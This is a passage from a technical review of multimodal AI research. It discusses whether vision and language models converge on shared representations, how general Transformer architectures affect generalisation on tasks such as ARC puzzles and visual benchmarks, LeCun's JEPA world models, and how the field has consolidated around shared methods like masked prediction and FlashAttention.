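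| Polar bear in the snow | Bus in the snow | Dog on a lawn | 0 |

The alignment is 3/4, or 0.75, compared with 0.33 for random choices. The polar bear scores 0 because its picture looks most like another snowy scene, but its caption is closest to one about another animal.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They scored alignment as the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Language models that predicted text better aligned better with vision models, although the highest score was only 0.16. The researchers left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

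Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised network that learns which things occur together. They show that the similarity it assigns to $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

Suppose dogs appear in 5% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with a lawn. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. If every picture had a caption that described it completely, this ratio would be the same in pictures and in text, and both networks would learn the same similarities. In a real example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and colour words by how they occur together in text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

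However, real captions never describe everything in an image, and some sentences can't be shown as a picture. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", and accept that two networks can't converge fully if their data contain different information.

### How far the agreement goes

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence was observational and coarse. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reported that the distinctions vision and language models share also reflect human judgements. The most serious challenge is *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026), which argues that two models can agree on a small collection just because it contains no better match.

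If someone adds a captioned picture of a taxi in the sunshine to the example, the caption nearest to "bus in the snow" becomes the one about the taxi, but the picture nearest to the bus is still the polar bear. The score for the original four items falls from 0.75 to 0.5, although neither model has changed.

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. Alignment fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall is not just a flaw in the measure. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, alignment between images and text stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories, but much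 less on finer distinctions such as which two pictures of a car are most alike.

More detailed captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. When ranking all pairs of images by similarity, vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58% as much as two vision models did. Within a single class the figure was 77 to 85%, so fine detail can't be the only source of disagreement, which fits the researchers' account less well.

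Other critics questioned how to read the scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for depth and width and finds that agreement on the overall layout largely disappears, while agreement on near neighbours remains.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two differences, because near-neighbour scores count only which items belong together, whereas most measures of overall layout also depend on distances. To separate the two, the paper measures overall layout without comparing distances, using the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After correction, models agreed on both these links and near neighbours, and larger models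 agreed more. Both kinds of agreement weakened when the distances also had to match. Models seem to converge on which items are related, but much less on how closely.

Researchers also dispute whether better language models still align better with vision. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow the 2024 trend when their ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. A reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026), attributes this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, alignment correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU exam questions when using the Wikipedia captions, and at 0.66 with careful human descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation to 0.59, so the quality of the captions matters more than their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly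 with mathematical problem-solving.

With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an alignment of just over 0.3. This was higher than the alignment between CLIP's two encoders, which were trained together on matching images and text. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues still used 1,024 items and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, so their reply supports the trend only for broad categories.

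### What makes representations converge?

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers a reason for the partial agreement. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to paired inputs. The paper proves that if the pairs in every modality connect the same scenes, separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, like two maps of one city with north in different directions. The proof assumes that the number of scenes is finite and that each input fully identifies its scene.

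The choice of training pairs strongly affects what a network learns. Two people's captions of one scene have little in common except the scene. Two halves of one caption also share the writer's choice of words, which isn't in any picture, so a network trained on halves uses part of its vector to represent style. Next-token prediction has the same weakness because it predicts a document's continuation from its beginning, and both share the writer's style.

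Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks on captions from the web. Pairing different captions of the same scene gave an alignment of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111. With 900 million samples, a 109-million-parameter network trained on caption pairs reached 0.184, ahead of the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 at 0.154, so the training objective can matter more than scale. The small network is far less capable than Qwen2.5, so high alignment evidently doesn't require great general ability.

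All these results come from comparing representations without changing them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) changed them. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's vectors that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps these directions from Llama 3.1, a text-only model, to Qwen3-VL, which also processes images. They then rotated the direction from "dog" to "elephant", which the fit had not included, and added it to the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL identified the animal as an elephant.

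Qwen3-VL had trained on images with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore used 19 Vision Transformers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A rotated word direction raised the score of the matching class above almost all others, even for classes left out of the fit, and the method also worked in reverse. This is the best evidence that the shared structure affects what models do. But people chose those 1,000 classes and named them with words, so language had some influence on the classifiers' training. Telling a dog from an elephant is also the kind of broad distinction on which Koepke and colleagues already found agreement.

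### From similar representations to better training

Even if separate networks converge, training on one modality may not improve another. *Better Together* (2025) tests whether it does by training one network on several modalities in turn, with shared weights and without matching examples across modalities. Adding unrelated text improved the network's performance on images, and extra data from other modalities also helped with audio. The paper proves that, under simple linear assumptions, such unpaired data can make a representation more informative about the world than data from one modality alone.

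This is compatible with Ma and Narayanan's digit experiment, because unpaired text can improve a network's image features even on tasks where the network needs paired examples to learn to combine text and images.

Huh and colleagues expected learning from images to help with text as well as the reverse, with each pixel worth some number of words to a language model. The experiments with blank images don't support this for ordinary text, where pictures made practically no difference. This may be because the structure that images and text share is coarse, and a language model has already learned most of it from text.

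### What language models learn about the visible world

Text describes what things look like, where they are and what they are made of. According to *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025), language models can write programs that draw scenes, and vision models trained on such drawings can handle real photographs. Han and colleagues studied which kinds of text give language models this ability.

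Researchers trained 3-billion-parameter language models on 30 billion tokens each, varying only the text. They then connected each model to the same image encoder by late fusion, trained it on the same images and questions, and gave it 16 visual tests. In one experiment, 16 models each learned from a single source of text. The models that did best on tests of counting and spatial understanding had trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or subjects rich in visual description, such as art and food.

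When the researchers then varied the proportions, visual performance kept improving until text that involves reasoning made up about 75% of the mixture. A small amount of text about the visible world was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best of 24 blends had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, and averaged 32.7%. The worst averaged 30.7%, and the researchers used a single random seed, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

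Reasoning and perception seem to come from different sources. Han and colleagues found that training on more reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy visual tests with all three image encoders they tried. Perception, such as recognising objects and reading words in an image, depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images. No specialised kind of text consistently improved perception. Broad web text worked best, especially for small and medium-sized objects, possibly because it mentions so many different things.

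The models' explanations also improved with code. As the proportion of code in the training text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. The average explanation became more than six times as long, so part of what the models learned from code may have been a habit of writing out steps.

Han and colleagues finally trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, with 33% reasoning text and 22% visual description. The other used a balanced mixture, with 52% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

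| Visual tests | Language mixture | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|
| General perception | 46.9% | 49.6% |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Science and mathematics | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Space, counting and puzzles | 46.3% | 46.6% |

The balanced model did better in every group despite having less visual description in its training, and it was slightly better at language too. However, it gained more on the two perception groups than on the two that rely more on reasoning, whereas the smaller experiments would suggest the opposite. It is therefore less certain that perception and reasoning are separate abilities than that the mixture helps.

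These results support two explanations. Models need some visual description in their training text, which suggests that they learn facts about appearance from it. The larger effect of code and mathematics fits better with the idea that models learn general operations, since code contains little about how things look.

### Which explanations need a shared architecture?

The idea of general operations depends on a shared architecture because it involves reusing weights, and a convolutional network has no attention layers to load a language model's attention weights into. The Transformer's design may also help before any learning. Lu and colleagues compared frozen Transformers and frozen recurrent networks, both with random weights. The Transformer scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and the best recurrent version scored 43.5%, though the two scored about the same on handwritten digits. Lu and colleagues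 did not tune the learning rates or test a recurrent network trained on text, so other architectures might also transfer what they learn from one modality to another.

Text contains knowledge about the visible world regardless of which architecture developers use. A language model only needs image features of the right length to apply that knowledge to pictures. A convolutional encoder can supply those features as well as a Transformer can, so late fusion is enough for this kind of transfer.

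Representations should converge even when models don't share an architecture. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem doesn't depend on the network's design, and Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models of varying designs, the more capable ones had more similar representations. But the main comparisons between vision and language since then have used Transformers for both. If the common design makes representations more alike, those comparisons overstate how much of the similarity comes from learning about the same world. Repeating them with a ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer that learned from the same teacher, such as the DINOv3 students, would test this directly.

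## Does one architecture for everything help or limit generalisation?

Generalisation is a model's ability to handle inputs that differ from its training data. The shared architecture does not seem to be the main limit on generalisation today. A Transformer given basic information about an image's layout can learn visual rules at least as well as a convolutional network. Many of its remaining failures could equally come from the tokens, the training data or the training objective. The clearest architectural limit is on problems that take many sequential steps, and most other standard networks share it.

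Generalisation covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others:

- **New examples:** recognising a dog in a photograph that was not in the training data.
- **New combinations:** putting a banana on the number 3 after training on bananas and numbers separately.
- **Longer inputs:** adding 50-digit numbers after training on ten-digit ones.
- **New environments:** controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

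ImageNet comparisons measure only the first of these, so the nearly equal scores of convolutional networks and Vision Transformers there do not answer most of the question.

### The case against a universal design

The argument that a universal design must limit generalisation starts from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. He proved that all learning methods are equally accurate on examples outside the training set when accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the data. With two labels, that average is 50%.

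Suppose two photographs remain to be labelled, and each could be a cat or a dog, so there are four possible labellings. A network that predicts "cat, dog" gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and none right under the last, for an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average, whatever the network learned beforehand. A learner can therefore beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others.

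Images have a spatial structure that convolutional networks build in and a Vision Transformer mostly has to learn. For example, it has to learn that when a 224-pixel-wide image is divided into 16-pixel patches, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

If both premises hold, a general design must learn from data what a specialised one has built in, and it fails when there is too little data. The Vision Transformer's poor results on small datasets in 2020 fit this conclusion, although better training later closed much of the gap.

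### Do real problems have something in common?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem but deny that it applies to real data. Real labels follow patterns, whereas almost all of the labellings in Wolpert's average are random noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that outputs the data $x$. For a random string of $n$ bits,

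$$P\big(K(x) \le n-k\big) \le 2^{1-k}$$

so at most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real image collections and tables far more than that, using trained networks as the compressors.

If real data from many fields are simple in this sense, a learner that prefers simple explanations can suit all of them. A standard bound makes the link precise. With probability $1-\delta$,

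$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the expected error on new examples, $\hat{R}$ is the error on the training examples, $K$ is the compressed size of the trained network in bits, and $n$ is now the number of examples. Take a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, with $\delta$ = 0.05. After 50,000 training examples, its error on new data can exceed its training error by at most 26 percentage points, and after a million examples by at most 6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the data are pictures, words or sounds.

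Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training small convolutional networks on tables about subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and the networks learned to predict the row's label. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so convolution's assumptions are false for this data. The networks still generalised well, and the generalisation bound accounted for most of their performance.

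Language models have a similar preference for simplicity. Researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences from more complex formulas. GPT-2 with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance, so some of the preference exists before training.

This is good evidence that one design can learn in many fields, but not that it learns from as little data as a specialised one. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues found that GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did better on small image collections, while a Vision Transformer did better on the larger ImageNet dataset. They then added the two networks' outputs together, with a penalty for relying on the Transformer, and the combination did well on both. This gives a single learner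 for small and large datasets, though it still contains a convolutional network.

### Soft assumptions instead of hard ones

A designer can also express an assumption as a preference that the data can override. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias. One of his examples fits a curve with a polynomial of high degree $J$ and penalises the higher powers more:

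$$L = -\ln p(y \mid f) + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^{j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Here $f$ is the polynomial, $y$ is the data, and $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If $\gamma$ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on $x$, but 1,024 when it is on $x^{10}$. The fit stays close to a straight line when the data lie on one, and bends only if a straight line would fit the data poorly. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size.

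The same approach works for symmetries. Wilson describes networks with a soft preference for treating a molecule the same way after rotation. These networks performed as well as networks with this rule built in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

Gruver and colleagues found in 2023 that, after training, Vision Transformers can respond to a shifted image more consistently than convolutional networks do. Convolution should guarantee this consistency, but real networks also shrink the image between layers. If a layer keeps only every other position, shifting the image by one pixel changes which values it keeps.

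Wilson argues that Transformers have a soft preference for solutions that compress well, and that this preference is stronger in larger networks, though he calls the reason an open question. His argument weakens the case for hard constraints more than it supports using one architecture for everything. In the molecule example, people still chose rotation as the preference to add.

### ARC puzzles as pictures

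The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a good test of these ideas because each puzzle has its own rule and gives only two to four examples of it. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Rules include reflecting a shape and letting coloured squares "fall" to the bottom.

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, 2024) reports that a plain Vision Transformer failed on ARC tasks even with plentiful, error-free training data. Li attributed the failure to the architecture and added stronger two-dimensional structure. The modified network could learn individual tasks from the training set but could not solve unseen ones.

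In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) solved many unseen ARC puzzles with a standard 18-million-parameter Vision Transformer. They trained it only on ARC data, about 400,000 grid pairs. For each new puzzle, they briefly trained the network further on that puzzle's few examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. The network then answered the puzzle with the grid shown at 510 positions and scales, and they submitted the two most common answers as its attempts.

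The Transformer scored 54.5%. An ensemble of Transformers and convolutional networks reached 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. Most of the Transformer's score depended on information about images that Hu and colleagues added step by step.

| Version of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One token per cell, without two-dimensional positions | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions | 43.0% |
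| Patches that can contain several colours | 45.4% |
| Grid placed at random on a larger canvas | 48.3% |
| Grid also enlarged by random amounts | 54.5% |

The gain from each addition depends on the order in which the additions are made. Removing the two-dimensional positions from the finished network lowered its score by only 3.5 points, presumably because it had learned some of the same things from the other additions.

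These assumptions about image structure went into the position vectors and the training data, while the main network stayed an ordinary Transformer. It also beat a convolutional network, the U-Net, at all three sizes that Hu and colleagues tried. With about 18 million parameters, the Transformer scored 54.5% and the U-Net 47.5%. Images therefore have a structure worth building in, at least when data are scarce, but this doesn't mean they need a separate architecture.

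Enough data can also replace such assumptions. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) notes that earlier methods mostly treated ARC as text, which hides the layout. Even so, the best language-model system in Hu and colleagues' comparison scored 79.6%, and large models have since scored well above that.

### Simple pictures, wrong answers

Large models are trained on far more data than Hu and colleagues used, yet they still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill, such as counting the mugs without steam rising from them, but with different details. For every group, at least three of four people had solved the original question.

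The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at each question. Their main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right four times in a row. It punishes small lapses heavily. If a model answers one question correctly five times out of six and never misses the other three, its score for the group is

$$\binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = 0.33$$

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A picture accompanied 58% of the questions, which accounts for some of this concentration but not all of it.

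More reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text. The table gives the strict score for one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at two settings.

| Type of question | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The models were most accurate on mathematics (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). People showed the reverse on the larger set of candidate questions, scoring highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%). Because the two groups answered different sets of questions, only the order of the subjects can be compared.

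Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results don't give the error rate in everyday use. Many of the pictures were also AI-generated. A language model classified the causes of the errors, though the share due to perception was almost the same, 72%, when a second model classified them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses across models.

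### Where do visual errors arise?

A model can miscount keys on a ring for several reasons, only some of which would be evidence against the architecture: the image encoder may have dropped the detail, the language model may have used the encoder's output badly, or the training data may have contained few examples of counting overlapping objects.

Detail can disappear before it reaches the main network, as lettering did in Yue and colleagues' tokenizer tests. Han and colleagues also linked perception mainly to the encoder and the later training with images. Lost detail would explain why longer reasoning improves vision so little, since reasoning can't restore what the tokens leave out.

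But lost detail can't be the whole explanation. In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the shortfall in the strict score, averaged over the models, came from questions that a model got right only some of the time. The picture was identical each time, so in many of these cases the model probably had the information it needed but used it unreliably. However, some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and this half also includes text questions. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the changed detail, which suggests it was following habits learned from data.

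The differences between models are also evidence against a fixed limit set by the architecture. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the vision groups, its successor Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. The companies don't disclose enough about their designs to rule out architectural changes as a partial cause of these differences.

Researchers could diagnose the failure directly by training a small classifier to answer the same questions from the encoder's vectors for the failed pictures. If the classifier succeeds, the information reached the language model, which did not use it. If the classifier fails, researchers can retrain the encoder with smaller patches, and then with more pictures of the difficult kind, to find out which change removes the error. Patches would be the cause only if making them smaller removed the error, and even then a Transformer could process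 smaller patches with more computation.

### Long and nested problems

The strongest architectural objection is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of rounds of calculation on a short problem as on a long one. A person evaluates 9 − (7 − (5 − (3 − 1))) from the inside outwards, and every extra pair of brackets adds a step. A network with 24 layers has 24 rounds however many brackets there are.

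Goldblum and colleagues cite two studies of such problems. In one, Transformers failed on simple tasks with a recursive structure. In the other, they learned shortcuts that gave the right answers in training but generalised poorly. In the bracket example, a shortcut might be a rule that works only for up to four pairs. It would pass any test on new examples of the same length but fail on longer ones.

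Writing out intermediate results gives a Transformer more computation, because each new token triggers another pass through the layers. This probably explains much of Gemini 4 Carbon's improvement on mathematics and rule-following. The computation is still limited, since the model can work with only a finite number of tokens at once. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost all standard architectures spend a bounded amount of computation on each input, so replacing the Transformer with a convolutional network would not remove the limit. They suggest networks, including recurrent ones, that can compute for longer on harder inputs.

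Recurrence alone does not guarantee better generalisation. On ARC, Hu and colleagues' Transformer beat two recurrent models built to reason in repeated steps, which scored 40.3% and 44.6%. Those models were also trained only on ARC data.

Length also causes trouble in video, but there the reason is that errors accumulate when a model predicts each moment from its own last prediction. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compared models that received camera images with models that received the exact state of a simulator. Predictions got worse over time in both cases, but faster from images, where they became almost as inaccurate as assuming that nothing would change. The median error on velocities was roughly 2 to 15 times larger from images. Much of the difficulty lies in working out speeds from pictures, which a model has to do before it can predict where anything will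 go.

### Is predicting tokens the wrong objective?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, thinks the main obstacle is what models learn to predict. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI and considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026, he argued that predicting the next word suits programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of what happens in the physical world is much less predictable. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also reports his favourite comparison, that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

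LeCun thinks predicting pixels has the same weakness. A model can predict the path of a ball across a lawn but not the position of every blade of grass. A loss on pixels still penalises the model for errors in the grass, which covers most of the picture.

LeCun's alternative is the JEPA, in a form that predicts the vectors of hidden content instead of the content itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of video. Software cuts each clip into small blocks and hides many of them. An encoder $E$ processes the visible part $x$, and a predictor $P$ estimates the vectors of the hidden blocks. The loss is

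$$L = \lVert P(\Delta_y, E(x)) - \text{sg}[\bar{E}(y)] \rVert_1$$

where $\Delta_y$ marks the positions of the hidden blocks and $\bar{E}(y)$ is the target. A second copy of the encoder produces the target from the video $y$, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. As before, sg blocks gradients. Without these precautions, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every block the same vector. With them, it can omit unpredictable detail such as the grass and keep what helps prediction.

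To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on 62 hours of robot video. It predicts how the vectors will change after a given movement. Planning works much as in Tong and colleagues' navigation tests, except that the software compares the picture of the goal with predicted vectors instead of generated views. The robot carries out the first movement, then the software plans again.

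The researchers tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, in laboratories that were not in its training data. The table gives success rates over ten trials in one of those laboratories. Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia, and Octo is a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
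| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes. This complicates the comparison, because V-JEPA 2-AC could try ten times as many movements. The models also differ in size and training data. For picking and placing, the robot received pictures of two intermediate stages, and the researchers adjusted the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

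*V-JEPA 2* therefore shows that predicting vectors can be enough for simple object handling in a new place, but it doesn't show that the objective is the reason. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) comes closer by testing whether models could tell possible videos from physically impossible ones. The earlier V-JEPA did so consistently, even with only 115 million parameters or a week of unique video. Comparable models that predict pixels performed at around chance, as did multimodal language models from 2024. However, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) still describes it as unclear how different objectives affect what video models learn about physics.

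Even if LeCun is right, the fault lies with the objective, not the shared architecture. The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both Vision Transformers, and Cosmos and Octo are built on Transformers too. The objectives can also be used together. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about video better than other models of about 8 billion parameters on several tests. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with fine contact fits LeCun's objection, but V-JEPA 2's robots only picked up cups and boxes, so there is no evidence yet that V-JEPA 2 handles fine contact better.

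### An experiment to separate the causes

Most of these studies compare complete systems that differ in architecture, data and objective. Separating the effects of the three requires training every combination. A minimal experiment would train a Transformer and a modern convolutional network with each of two objectives, predicting pixels or predicting vectors, on both a small and a large collection of video. Each of the eight resulting models would get the same amount of computation and tuning.

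Suppose the Transformers score 60 with pixel prediction and 70 with vector prediction, while the convolutional networks score 62 and 72. Changing the objective then makes a difference of ten points, and changing the architecture makes a difference of two. If the convolutional networks instead lead by ten points on the small dataset but have no lead on the large one, the Transformer only needs more data to catch up. A lead that persisted as the data grew would be evidence that the Transformer's general design is a real limit.

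Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) keeps the predictor the same and changes only how the loss scores its output: against the future frame's vector, against that frame's pixels, or by whether it picks the right frame out of several. The 2025 study of intuitive physics varied the data, the objective and the model size in turn. The full experiment would also have to vary the architecture.

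*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) proposes a theoretical comparison instead, calculating how probable each architecture makes the correct answers before any training. According to the book, the best architecture will probably depend on the data and the task. For that reason, the eight models should be tested separately on new examples, new combinations, longer inputs and new environments. A single average could hide that a design recognises unfamiliar photographs well but fails on videos longer than its training clips.

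## What has a shared architecture changed in AI research?

The shared architecture has made it easier to move training methods and software from one field to another, and it has given companies a reason to merge research teams. The most commonly cited drawbacks are the expense of entering the field and the spread of flaws from a few popular models. Both come more from the scale of training and the reuse of weights than from the Transformer's design. The fields have also converged less than the largest laboratories' work suggests, since much of applied science still relies on convolutional networks.

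### How far the fields have converged

Karpathy (2021), in *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, recalled that about ten years earlier, vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning were so separate that nobody could read papers across them. By late 2021, he wrote, the networks in all four were starting to look identical, and about 200 lines of code could define one. Language research had advanced the most. Anna Rumshisky of the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that it had been "sort of a latecomer" to deep learning, behind computer vision, until Transformers changed that.

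The best figures on adoption come from language research. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2022. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while Transformers rose from zero to 47%. Counting keywords would have missed much of this change, because only about a quarter of the papers that had abandoned recurrence contained the word "transformer".

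Researchers published well over 17,000 papers on Vision Transformers in 2022, according to *AI's Eyes Evolve*, and many of them combined attention with convolution. In *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2022) called the Transformer a candidate general-purpose architecture, but they did not expect convolutional networks to disappear as abruptly as recurrent ones had.

That forecast has held up. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists the pretrained models that scientific papers have used most since 2023. They include ResNet-152, a convolutional network from 2015, and BERT-Large, a Transformer from 2018.

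| Field | Most used model | Its share | Average age of models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | ResNet-152 | 15% | 6.2 years |
| Engineering | ResNet-152 | 14% | 6.1 years |
| Medicine | ResNet-152 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| Computer science | ResNet-152 | 9% | 4.9 years |
| Linguistics | BERT-Large | 19% | 3.6 years |

*From inference to prediction* (2026) argues that the Transformer made convolutional networks redundant for many tasks. If so, many scientists have not changed their methods accordingly. The most frequent technique in the study's collection of papers from 1990 to 2025 was logistic regression, a statistical method much older than either network.

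### Masked prediction

BERT learned language by filling in hidden word fragments, which made up about 15% of each text. A network would learn almost nothing from a photograph with so little hidden, because it could copy the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Meta's masked autoencoder of 2021 therefore hides about 75% of the patches. Its encoder processes only the visible ones, and a much smaller decoder fills in the rest. With 49 of 196 patches visible, each attention head in the encoder computes 2,401 scores instead of 38,416. Hogarth and Benaich report that a ViT-Huge trained this way on ImageNet alone reached 87.8% accuracy, close to the 88.6% that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had achieved with 303 million labelled images.

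This method did depend on the architecture. A Transformer can leave out the hidden tokens, but a convolution slides across a complete grid. When Meta adapted the method to convolutional networks in ConvNeXt V2 (2023), it needed a new normalisation layer and sparse convolutions that skip the hidden regions. Speech required a different change because recordings come with no list of words to predict. Hsu and colleagues first had to create labels for HuBERT by sorting sounds into groups.

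### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their 2020 scaling law to the loss on text. When Google researchers trained Vision Transformers of up to 2 billion parameters in 2021, they measured classification errors instead, and a plain power law did not fit. They used

$$E = c + a\,(C+d)^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ is the computation, and the other letters are fitted constants. The constant $c$ is the error that remains however much computation the model gets, and $d$ flattens the curve for very small budgets.

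Robotics researchers also had to change how they measured the amount of training data. In 2024, Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and found that success in unfamiliar surroundings roughly followed a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Past a certain point, more demonstrations in the same place added little. They had to run thousands of trials on real robots to measure this, because a low prediction loss does not guarantee that a robot completes its task.

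Scaling laws would probably have spread without a shared architecture, since Smith and colleagues found the same kind of regularity in convolutional networks.

### Fast attention

A graphics processor has a small, fast memory on the chip and a large, slow one beside it. Standard attention code writes every score to the slow memory. With 16,384 tokens, that is 268 million scores per head, or 537 megabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, works through the tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals instead of storing every score.

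In the "dogs chase cats" example, the exponentials for "dogs" and "chase" add up to 5.11, and their weighted values add up to (46.1, 5.0). Adding "cats" brings the totals to 7.14 and (46.1, 25.3). Dividing the second total by the first gives (6.5, 3.5), the same answer as before, and the software never had to store the full list of weights. (The real program also rescales the totals to keep the exponentials from growing too large.)

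FlashAttention works for any sequence of tokens, so vision and speech models could adopt it as soon as it appeared. The main obstacle was the mask, because FlashAttention originally supported only full or causal attention, while a model like Transfusion needs two-way attention within each image and causal attention elsewhere. In 2024, the PyTorch software library added FlexAttention, which lets a developer describe such a mask in a few lines and turns it into fast code.

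### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at one problem. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if negative. If one of four attempts succeeds and has a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73, and the advantage of each failure is −0.58.

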